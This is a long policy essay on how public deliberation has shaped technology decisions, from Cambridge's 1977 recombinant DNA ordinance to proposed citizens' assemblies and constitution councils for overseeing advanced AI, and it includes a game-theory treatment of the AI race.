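The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. In a transcript from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Scientists asked whether the risk was zero answered in probabilities, which reassured few people. Both supporters and opponents of the research spoke, but *Current Opinion* (1976), by the activist group Science for the People, includes the complaint that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers.

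At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, while work at lower levels continued. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

### A board without biologists

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. A letter to councillors records his reasoning (City of Cambridge, 1976). Sullivan had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also considered a board of scientists. But the dispute existed because scientists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who hadn't already made up their minds.

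Sullivan therefore appointed the health commissioner and eight residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and an infectious disease doctor. He chose them himself, without a lottery, and several had held public office or worked in health. They were laypeople only in molecular biology, so the case is better evidence about what non-specialists can do with enough time than about sortition.

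Their main question was whether P3 research in Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". They could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, and hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Even if each of these roughly 35 meetings lasted only two hours, they would have spent more time on one type of laboratory than the British Biometrics Council spent on a whole field of technology.

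### From report to ordinance

The board's report of 21 December recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The most important required P3 laboratories to use host organisms that met a standard called EK2, such as a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who disagreed with the project's critics, thought this rule strict enough for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher", according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. The idea for the rule came from a University of Michigan study, so the residents only had to judge whether the extra safety was worth the inconvenience.

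The council received the report on 5 January 1977. Vellucci proposed a further 90-day ban on the research, and the council agreed to 30 days. Counting from the July vote, the moratorium would have run out around 6 February. On 7 February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a permanent ban and then passed the board's recommendations 9–0. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit to record his opposition (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

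The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to all such research in the city, whoever paid for it. It also required:

- a manual of procedures and safety training for laboratory staff
- a community representative with no ties to the institution on each university's safety committee
- tests to check that host organisms were pure and whether the altered ones resisted common antibiotics
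- health monitoring of laboratory workers, and an investigation of any unusual illness

The ordinance banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee of at least five members to review every research proposal and visit laboratories. Harvard could easily have afforded the $200-a-day fine for violations, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

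### Why the council could act

The council could carry out the board's advice itself, because the laboratories were inside the city and its health commissioner could close them. It also had a reason to decide quickly. MIT had P3 laboratories ready but couldn't use them during the moratorium, so supporters of the research needed an answer as much as opponents did. AI companies usually have little reason to want a quick decision, because they keep building systems while a government consults.

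The board's answer was also easier to enact because the question called for a yes, a no or a yes with conditions, and because the NIH guidelines gave the council a technical text to build on. A panel asked to decide how genetics should develop over the next five years would have produced something much harder to put into law.

The council may have found the advice easy to accept because the board recommended allowing research that Harvard, MIT and the federal government all wanted. Nobody knows whether the council would have followed a recommendation to stop it. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who guided the proposals through, said the city couldn't stop the research anyway, because if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories, they would do it in "their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

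Leber argues that historians, journalists and activists turned the Cambridge dispute into a political myth about public participation, and that the events were less revolutionary than the story. His argument is a good reason to doubt that citizens took control of science in 1977, but the text of the ordinance and the vote still show that a lay board's advice became enforceable law.

### Keeping the committee useful

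Ten months later the new committee still wasn't sure what its job was. None of its members had served on the review board, and its chairman asked former board members for "guidance and help", according to *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977). Hayes told him that the universities were responsible for following the guidelines, and that the committee should keep in touch with researchers and inspect laboratories. The residents on the review board had spent four months learning the subject, but the city had done little to pass on what they knew.

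The committee became a more conventional regulator when companies arrived. In 1980 Biogen, a firm based in Switzerland, proposed a commercial laboratory in Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the council voted 8–1 the following year, with Vellucci opposed, to extend the rules to private firms and make them share the cost of enforcement staff. Firms also needed a permit. According to Lipson, applicants had to tell the committee which genes they would alter, show it their floor plans and explain how they would dispose of waste, and city staff then inspected the laboratory.

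These rules did not drive the industry away. The city had granted 50 biotech licences by 2003, and 130 companies hold permits now. Lipson, who was the city's director of environmental health and so had an interest in a favourable account, writes that Biogen officials considered the established review process part of the city's appeal. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler's history of the region's biotechnology rules, also concludes that local regulation enabled the commercial industry. Harvard and MIT were probably a much bigger attraction than the ordinance. Still, Cambridge's experience suggests that a strict local regulator does not necessarily send companies elsewhere.

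Boston had an almost identical ordinance but let its enforcement committee lapse. When Boston University proposed a biodefence research laboratory in the early 2000s, it disclosed few details and, according to Lipson, largely set the terms of the public debate. The ordinance was little use to residents' groups and Boston's own health commission without a committee to apply it, so they asked the Cambridge committee for help.

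### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" and had an independent board run it. Ministers promised to take the results into account and respond publicly, but they did not promise to follow them.

Over six weeks that summer, people held hundreds of meetings and returned about 37,000 feedback forms, which anyone could fill in. Most of the forms were hostile to GM crops. The organisers also convened 77 people chosen to reflect the wider population, who met twice, with two weeks in between to learn about the subject. They started out less hostile but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more. The board concluded that the public was uneasy about GM and that few people wanted early commercial growing. A separate University of East Anglia survey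 found the wider public more ambivalent than the forms suggested.

In March 2004 the government said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban. It opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown that the weedkillers used with them harmed farmland wildlife. It accepted one type of GM maize with conditions, but three weeks later Bayer withdrew the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

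People who opposed GM crops therefore got almost everything they wanted, though mostly for reasons other than the debate. Ministers based their decisions on the field trials, and Bayer based its decision on money. Ministers also had limited freedom, because under European Union law they were expected to justify a refusal with evidence of harm to health or the environment, and public dislike did not count. The debate may have made them readier to impose strict conditions on the maize, but there is no way to tell from the decisions alone.

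### A promise "without a filter"

President Emmanuel Macron made a much bigger promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. He said he would send its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. He set up the convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had started over a fuel tax. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could, in a spirit of social justice, cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030.

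The members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate adopted 149 proposals in June 2020. President Macron accepted 146 and rejected three: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then weakened many of the proposals he had accepted. The members asked for an end to domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. They wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, but the government started it at 1,800 kg. Some ideas survived largely intact, such as a ban on outdoor heaters on café terraces. The members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's treatment of their proposals and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

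The members also wanted the constitution to commit France to protecting the climate, and Macron agreed to a referendum on it. But both houses of parliament had to approve the same wording first. They never did, and the government gave up in July 2021.

The number of proposals also mattered, because each of the 149 affected some industry or ministry, which could bargain over its own item without attacking the convention as a whole. The Cambridge council had only one short set of rules to vote on. It was also unclear what would count as keeping the promise of "without a filter". The government could cite evidence that it had acted on most of the proposals, and the members could cite evidence that it had gutted them.

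### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is the most detailed study of what happens to public comments on AI. It compares one consultation each in the United States, Colombia and Australia, all of which published the comments they received. The rates per million residents in the table are rough calculations from national populations.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
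|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Responses per million residents | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of public responses |

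Few people would have come across the American or Colombian consultation by chance. The US agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published a formal notice, and its head mentioned the consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks. The notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on its website and posted about it on social media five days before it closed. The ministry didn't attach the draft roadmap, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

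Australia made more effort. Its industry department published a discussion paper, held an online town hall for 345 people and ran 11 roundtables with 204 participants in total. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated system that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for money. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to respond, so publicity may not explain all of Australia's higher rate of response.

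They treat the low numbers as a failure in all three countries. More publicity would have brought in people whom officials rarely hear from, and some would have known about problems that companies and academics had missed. But even ten times as many responses would not have been a representative sample.

The more damaging finding is that neither the American agency's final report nor Colombia's final roadmap showed how public comments had influenced it. The head of the American agency said it had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Colombia published its roadmap six days after the consultation closed and stated that public feedback had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found the same structure and content as in the draft. When Moreno asked about this, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. A team could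 read 73 responses in six days, but without a list of changes, nobody outside the ministry can check what it did with them.

In its January 2024 reply, the Australian government linked public concerns to particular measures. For example, it answered calls for specialist oversight by setting up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards and promising to explore a permanent advisory body. It had received submissions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others.

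Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless put Australia in the same category as the other two. They use a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide, and conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was "responsive", because none really changed its policies. This seems too harsh on Australia, since they themselves credit the feedback with influencing the creation of the expert group. Grouping the three together also obscures the study's most useful contrast. A critic can look up Australia's measures and check whether they answer the comments, but can't do the same with a statement that officials listened.

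Even a documented reply does not guarantee that public input will have lasting influence. The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024, then dropped the plan in December 2025. People who notice such reversals have less reason to comment next time. In a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

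### Replies to the Belgian and European panels

The Belgian citizens' panel on AI finished too late to affect the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, between the panel's first and second weekends. National governments gave final approval on 21 May, four days before the panel was due to present its conclusions to policymakers.

Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the panel was not meant to replace legislators. He said it would be an "amazing success" if the EU took the findings into account in its strategic plans for AI, or if a later presidency held its own citizens' assembly. That June, national leaders adopted the EU's general strategic agenda for the next five years. It presents AI mainly as a technology in which Europe should build its own capacity, and it doesn't mention the panel. Some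 of its aims overlap with the members' wishes, but EU leaders had wanted a stronger European technology industry long before the panel of 60 Belgians met.

Belgium could not easily make a firmer promise, because a country holds the EU presidency for only six months and can't make the Commission propose a law. The foreign ministry could publish the panel's report and invite officials to hear it, but other institutions would have to make the decisions that members wanted.

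The European Commission proposes EU laws, so it had more power over the subjects that its own panel on democratic resilience discussed. When the panel delivered its recommendations, the Commission said they would inform its work and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it had presented in November 2025, according to The Brussels Times. Almost any later policy could be described as "informed" by the recommendations. To show how it used them, the Commission would have to publish a response to each one, including those it rejects.

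### When companies ask

AI companies can act on public input about their own products without waiting for a parliament. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a document that sets out how they should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted online on proposed principles and could add their own. The organisers kept those with support across groups of people who otherwise disagreed.

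About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The company trained a small experimental model on each version. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. This result weakens one practical objection to public input, that it would make a model worse.

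Anthropic used one principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, to train the Claude 3 models in 2024, but did not adopt the constitution as a whole for its products. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries about its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules. Meta and other companies have also taken part in Stanford's deliberations.

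Each of these exercises assumed that the company would build the system. The newsletter Obsolete objected to that assumption in November 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and had written that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Obsolete replied that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. It called Anthropic's exercise little more than "dressed up" market research, because companies decide whether and how to use what people tell them.

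In a February 2026 podcast, Amodei raised the possibility that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, though he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are so slow. He told CBS in September that he would consider joint oversight by democratic governments. He didn't want to hand the technology to just one, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He also said that such an arrangement would take years. As Obsolete points out, he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so the oversight could come after the systems it was supposed to govern.

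Obsolete also claims that people would never vote to build such systems, but the evidence for this is less clear. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell sharply when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Many people seem to prefer placing conditions on the technology to refusing it, and the Cambridge board also recommended conditions.

A company could reasonably say that it can't settle whether anyone should build advanced AI, because a rival might carry on if it stopped. Harvard couldn't have settled the question of recombinant DNA research for MIT either. The city of Cambridge asked the question instead, and its answer applied to both universities. The objection that the public isn't asked whether to build advanced AI is therefore more serious for governments than for companies. A survey about how a chatbot should behave can help a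 company improve the chatbot, but the company would mislead people if it presented the results as public consent to building advanced AI.

### When public input changes a decision

Cambridge had several advantages at once, so nobody can tell from that case alone which were necessary. Comparing it with the other cases helps to answer that question.

A body that consults the public should have the power to act on the results. The Belgian presidency couldn't change the AI Act, and Macron couldn't amend the constitution without parliament. But this power achieves little on its own. Anthropic had complete control over Claude's constitution and took only one principle from the public, because nothing obliged it to do more or to explain what it left out.

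Timing seems at least as important. The Cambridge board reported during the moratorium, and the council had to decide before it ended. The Belgian panel was due to present its conclusions four days after governments had approved the law. An authority that is serious about public input can set its decision date first and schedule the panel to finish a month or two earlier.

Authorities don't seem to need to make grand promises. The Cambridge residents were formally only advising the health commissioner, and nobody told them that the council would adopt their report. The French members had a president's promise and ended up feeling cheated. A commitment to answer every recommendation in writing, with reasons and by a set date, would be easier to keep, and outsiders could see when the authority had broken it. Of the three governments that asked about AI, Australia's came closest to this.

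A narrow question makes an evasive reply harder, but it can also exclude the most important choice, as it did when companies asked only how a chatbot should behave. The Cambridge question was narrow but still allowed the board to say no. An equivalent question for advanced AI would be whether a particular kind of training run should go ahead in a particular country, and under what conditions.

None of these cases shows an authority stopping a valuable technology mainly because citizens asked it to. The Cambridge board gave conditional approval, and GM maize failed in Britain when its maker withdrew it. If a panel advised a government to refuse permission for a new AI model that companies and ministers both wanted, even a good question and a firm deadline might not be enough to make the government follow that advice.

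## Proposals to give citizens a permanent role in AI oversight

In an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that nobody had voted on the huge changes AI might bring. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei answered "no one". The interview aired in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but a clip spread on social media in late November 2026, and people argued about it as though it were new.

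Amodei proposed more regulation, which a legislature can provide without consulting citizens further. Others want citizens to have a permanent role in overseeing AI. Most citizens' panels on the subject reported once and then dissolved, so their members had little chance to follow what happened to their advice, whereas a permanent body could keep asking about it.

### Whether the public should decide

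One argument for a public say is that AI can harm people who never chose to use it. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore objects that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. However, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that one signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said separately that choices about AI should be made collectively and democratically, not by market forces.

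Another argument for giving citizens a role is that it could reduce public opposition to AI. The legal scholar Frazier (2026) warns in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that a mass movement against AI becomes more likely if developers ignore their "social license", meaning the public's willingness to let an industry operate. The votes against data centres in November suggest that he is right about public anger. It is harder to know whether an earlier say would have reduced that anger, since many of those voters were protecting their water supply and would have objected at any stage.

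The case against comes from a commentary in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, responding to the recirculated clip. It argues that fear outweighs other feelings, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. "GM Nation?" offers some evidence for this, since the people who deliberated in it grew more worried as they learned. But the Cambridge review board accepted genetic research with conditions, and deliberation made Norwegians more supportive of AI in public services. Fear would probably have the most influence in a yes-or-no vote without conditions, which hardly anyone is proposing for advanced AI.

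Townhall also argues that most people can't imagine anything beyond what already exists. It then concedes that nobody can see the future clearly, which applies to company executives as well as voters. Citizens can say how much risk they would accept without predicting which products will succeed.

The argument about markets is better. People who dislike AI can refuse to use it, but ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which is good evidence that people find it useful. However, customers' choices don't reflect harm to other people, such as someone whose bank account a hacker empties using the same model, and nobody can refuse to buy a model that is still in training. People can also like a product and want rules for it, as most of the AI enthusiasts in Navigator's poll did.

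Finally, Americans can vote out their elected representatives, but they couldn't vote out the members of a randomly chosen panel. Townhall adds that the founders deliberately made it hard for Congress to pass anything large. But when Congress doesn't act on AI, it leaves the decision to the companies, as it has so far. That is a good reason to put pressure on representatives, but a much weaker reason to replace them with a panel. Rose says American confidence in both the federal government and technology executives has "cratered", but a new citizens' body would also have to earn trust, and most people would never have heard of its members.

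The Townhall commentary argues that democracy should be reserved for deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. A law creating an oversight body makes those decisions, since it sets who may inspect a laboratory or stop a model. Someone could therefore accept the whole commentary, leave product design to engineers, and still want the public to have a say in who oversees those engineers.

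### A global assembly that watches the race

Hélène Landemore of Yale University and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, have long argued for global deliberation on AI. In an essay with Andrew Sorota, Landemore (2023) accepted that new government agencies for AI might be part of the solution, but also called for something more ambitious and more democratic.

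*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The essay appeared 11 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Landemore and Tang think that company leaders who want to slow down can't agree to do so on their own, because each fears that a rival will carry on. They think the assembly would help rivals trust each other.

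Slowing down would apply only to some AI. On a Japanese television programme in September, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Tang thinks translation software should keep accelerating, but the computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to areas that people know are safe. Tang and Landemore would like people outside the companies to help decide which systems to slow down.

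Landemore's August essay describes how a global process could work in three stages:

- Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would draft a common statement and show where regions disagree.
- Participants would then discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct or replace what the models wrote.
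- Over several years, countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

The first stage includes the question of who should govern AI, so this is one of the few proposals that would ask people around the world about oversight directly. Landemore points out that the technology exists. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But people who don't use Claude, such as farmers without internet access, may have quite different views. Landemore admits that such a document would have limited legitimacy at first, but adds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion.

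### The stag hunt in numbers

The September essay borrows a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

For Landemore and Tang, the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one laboratory or country can gain by racing ahead alone. They see the race between companies as part of a race between countries. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

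The table gives invented payoffs for one laboratory, where a higher number is better. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **The laboratory races** | 3 | 2 |

If both slow down, neither has a reason to change, because racing alone would bring 3 instead of 4. If both race, neither wants to be the only one to stop, because that would bring 0 instead of 2. Which of these two stable situations they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

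Let *p* be the chance, in the laboratory's opinion, that its rival will slow down. On average it can expect:

slowing down: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed two thirds. A laboratory that thought its rival was slightly more likely than not to slow down would still race, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

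Now suppose that racing alone yields 5, perhaps because a short lead would bring a lasting military or commercial advantage. Slowing down still yields 4*p*, but racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is better by 2 − *p*. A laboratory would gain 1 by racing even if it were certain that its rival would slow down, so no assurance about the rival can make slowing down the better choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang say that neither AI race is a simple prisoner's dilemma.

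They may be right, but that depends on what leaders believe. Leaders will value a shared slowdown above a temporary lead if they think a careless race could ruin everyone, including the winner, but not if they think the danger is exaggerated. With the other payoffs unchanged, the required *p* rises from two thirds to 80% if the payoff from racing alone is 3.5, and to 100% if it is 4. The argument for assurance is therefore weakest for leaders who doubt the danger, though they are the ones who most need persuading.

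A slowdown also gets harder to maintain with more companies. If each of five laboratories has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, and one defector is enough to end the slowdown, then the chance that a given laboratory's four counterparts all keep their word is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, just below the two thirds it needs.

Inspection can do more than reassure people, because it can change the payoffs. Go back to the case in which racing alone pays 5, and suppose that inspectors catch a lone racer half the time, early enough for its rival to start racing again. Both then get 2. On average, racing alone is now worth (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, and slowing down alone is worth (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. Slowing down is the better choice when

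4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which again requires *p* to exceed two thirds. Good inspectors can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, provided that catching a cheat leads to something.

### What an assembly could add without inspectors

Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness every side finds credible. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival has little reason to believe a favourable report, and a rival government has even less.

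An assembly could help with that second problem. In a hypothetical example, a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping to an agreed slowdown. Inspectors would detect 80% of violations and never accuse an honest laboratory. But the laboratory pays the inspectors, so the government thinks there is a 50% chance that they would hide a violation they found. It therefore expects a violation to become public only 40% of the time. The table shows how confident the government should be that its rival is complying after the inspectors report no violation.

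| Who gives the favourable report | Chance that a violation would have come out | Confidence that the rival is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly without access to any inspection | 0% | 50% |
| Inspectors whom the laboratory pays | 40% | 63% |
| The same inspectors, if an assembly makes a cover-up impossible | 80% | 83% |

A citizens' assembly that can't see any evidence doesn't change the government's confidence that its rival isn't cheating, because even honest members would say the same thing either way. An assembly does help when the inspectors are already good and the problem is trust in them. In that case, it raises the government's confidence from 63% to 83%, above the two-thirds threshold at which slowing down is worthwhile in the stag hunt.

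To have this effect, the assembly would need some control over the inspectors. It could appoint them, pay them from public money, question them in public and choose the thresholds. It wouldn't have to employ engineers, but it would still depend on the access that laboratories have so far granted voluntarily. It is fair to doubt that a Chinese laboratory would admit foreign inspectors just because an assembly of strangers had chosen them.

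### A hundred citizens and three constitutions

In June 2026, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, proposed a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. AI constitutions are documents like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude.

The council would have 100 randomly selected members who together represent the country and serve for two years. Before starting, they would spend three months learning about AI and how constitutions shape it. Experts from government and industry would write the training material, and CAISI, the federal testing office, would help compile and check it.

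Members would then choose three constitutions written by others. AI companies, nonprofits and universities could submit candidates, as could any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would analyse the candidates and test how models behave under each. The chosen constitutions would stand for two years. If advances in AI made one inadequate before then, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments.

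The council's power would come from federal spending. A company that wanted government contracts would have to train the models it sold to the government on one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to refuse and give up the contracts, and thinks that large private customers would adopt the same standard. Those customers matter because businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

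Frazier's proposal would give citizens a binding decision, which almost no panel on AI has had, and Congress could set it up without the agreement of other countries. Choosing between finished texts is a manageable task for 100 people. But if the three largest developers each submitted their existing constitution and the council chose all three, no company would have to change anything. Reserving one of the three places for a text from outside the industry would prevent this.

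Chance would also matter more than it should. If 55% of Americans preferred one constitution to another, about one in five randomly drawn councils would still lack a majority for it. Deliberation might change some minds, but a company could reasonably complain if it had to retrain a model every two years because different people had been drawn. Requiring 60 votes for a new council to replace a constitution would help.

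A good constitution wouldn't amount to oversight of advanced AI either. It sets out how a model should behave, but developers can't yet be sure that the model will follow it. Frazier's council would have no say in how a company tests its models, whether it reports an incident or when a training run should stop. The council could work alongside a dedicated oversight body, but it wouldn't remove the need for one.

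### Five formats for a global deliberation

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, has worked for several years on how people in many countries could deliberate together. Its meetings with partners Iswe and Kiito led to an options paper on global deliberation about AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the options paper recommended links to official institutions, funding for large-scale deliberation, infrastructure for learning and connections with social movements.

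*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), a submission to the United Nations, describes five formats that organisers have already used or are planning.

| Format | Example | Who took part, and for how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' review of a summit | People's Panel on AI, beside the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 | People with no particular experience of AI governance, four days | Recommendations, after questioning experts from the summit |
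| Conversations between experts and the public | Hopes and Fears Lab, at the same summit | AI experts and members of the public, in short informal talks | No formal result |
| Distributed dialogue | Generative AI in Education, UK, 2025 | More than 1,000 students in their own classrooms, over six weeks | Changes to government standards for AI in schools |
| Deliberative poll in many countries | Global Coalition for Inclusive AI | Planned for more than 100 countries | None yet |
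| Transnational assembly | Global Citizens' Assembly on climate, linked to the COP30 summit | 100 people chosen by lottery, with over 40 hours of learning | Policy recommendations |

According to Davies, only the classroom dialogue changed an official rule. Connected by Data worked on that dialogue, so it isn't a neutral judge of the project's success. The ministry that received the students' views had commissioned the exercise and controlled the standards in question. None of the cross-border formats had a comparable authority to report to.

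A deliberative poll and an assembly would be the most useful of the five methods for a question about oversight. The poll could show whether informed people in Kenya and Canada want the same kind of body. An assembly could explain why and suggest what the body should do. Informal conversations are better for helping experts understand what worries people, and nobody should tally the opinions expressed in them.

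Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed the launch of a permanent global assembly in September 2024, and it was due to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026, according to Patel and Wilson, who both work on it. In May 2026 Connected by Data was still asking the UN for commitments to an assembly on AI, because these would help it raise money. The delay shows how hard it is to fund an assembly that no government has promised to listen to.

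Organisers also disagree about who should take part. Davies says global discussions leave out groups including young and old people, indigenous communities and the workers who label data for AI companies. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) reports that participants at the Edinburgh event wanted their permanent assembly to include the people most affected by AI decisions, including children. But a lottery that mirrors the world's population would select very few data workers, and possibly none in a group of 100. One solution is to keep the assembly representative and have it hear from the most affected people as witnesses, much as the British biometrics council drew on its separate workshops.

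### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 2,000 people attended, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026). Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Iswe Foundation and the University of Sheffield used the occasion to launch a campaign for a "Citizens' Track", which would make public deliberation a regular part of the Dialogue. Davies and Colom (2025) had begun making the case the previous autumn in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*.

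The Citizens' Track would consist of assemblies held by communities around the world, and possibly a transnational civic assembly, rather than a council with members like Frazier's. The campaign wants the UN to create "docking points" for these assemblies, such as a chance to influence the agenda beforehand or a slot in the main programme. Participants would get most of their information from shared learning materials. In September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website.

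The campaign can point to plenty of experience. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) reports that a case book accompanying the campaign's white paper covers more than 80 participatory exercises on AI in five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These numbers show that people are willing to take part, but not how often an authority changed course afterwards, which would be more persuasive evidence.

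To show public demand, Davies cites a global survey in which 70% of people considered AI regulation necessary, and a British one in which the share wanting AI legislation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But neither figure measures whether people want to participate in oversight, since a person may want strict laws on AI because they would like someone else to deal with it.

In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies hopes that participation will produce accountability through community audits, social licence and "hard civic power". The Global Dialogue has no power over companies or governments, so a community assembly's recommendation would have to pass through the Dialogue, a national government and probably a regulator before it affected an AI lab.

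The campaign's best idea is a less conspicuous one, a permanent mechanism for tracking how public input shaped each Dialogue and telling participants what happened. This would cost little and wouldn't require any state to give up authority. It would also address the main failing of the American and Colombian consultations on AI, which was that people couldn't see what officials had done with their comments.

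### Which jobs suit citizens

Oversight of advanced AI involves at least four tasks: setting values, diagnosing incidents, choosing emergency responses and reviewing conduct afterwards. Citizens are much better suited to some than to others.

Setting values means deciding what AI is for and how much risk is acceptable in return for its benefits. A citizens' assembly is well suited to this work because there is no single correct answer that an expert could supply, people must compare different kinds of harm, and the decision can usually wait a few months. The French climate convention did similar work when it worked out how to share the burden of meeting a target the government had already set.

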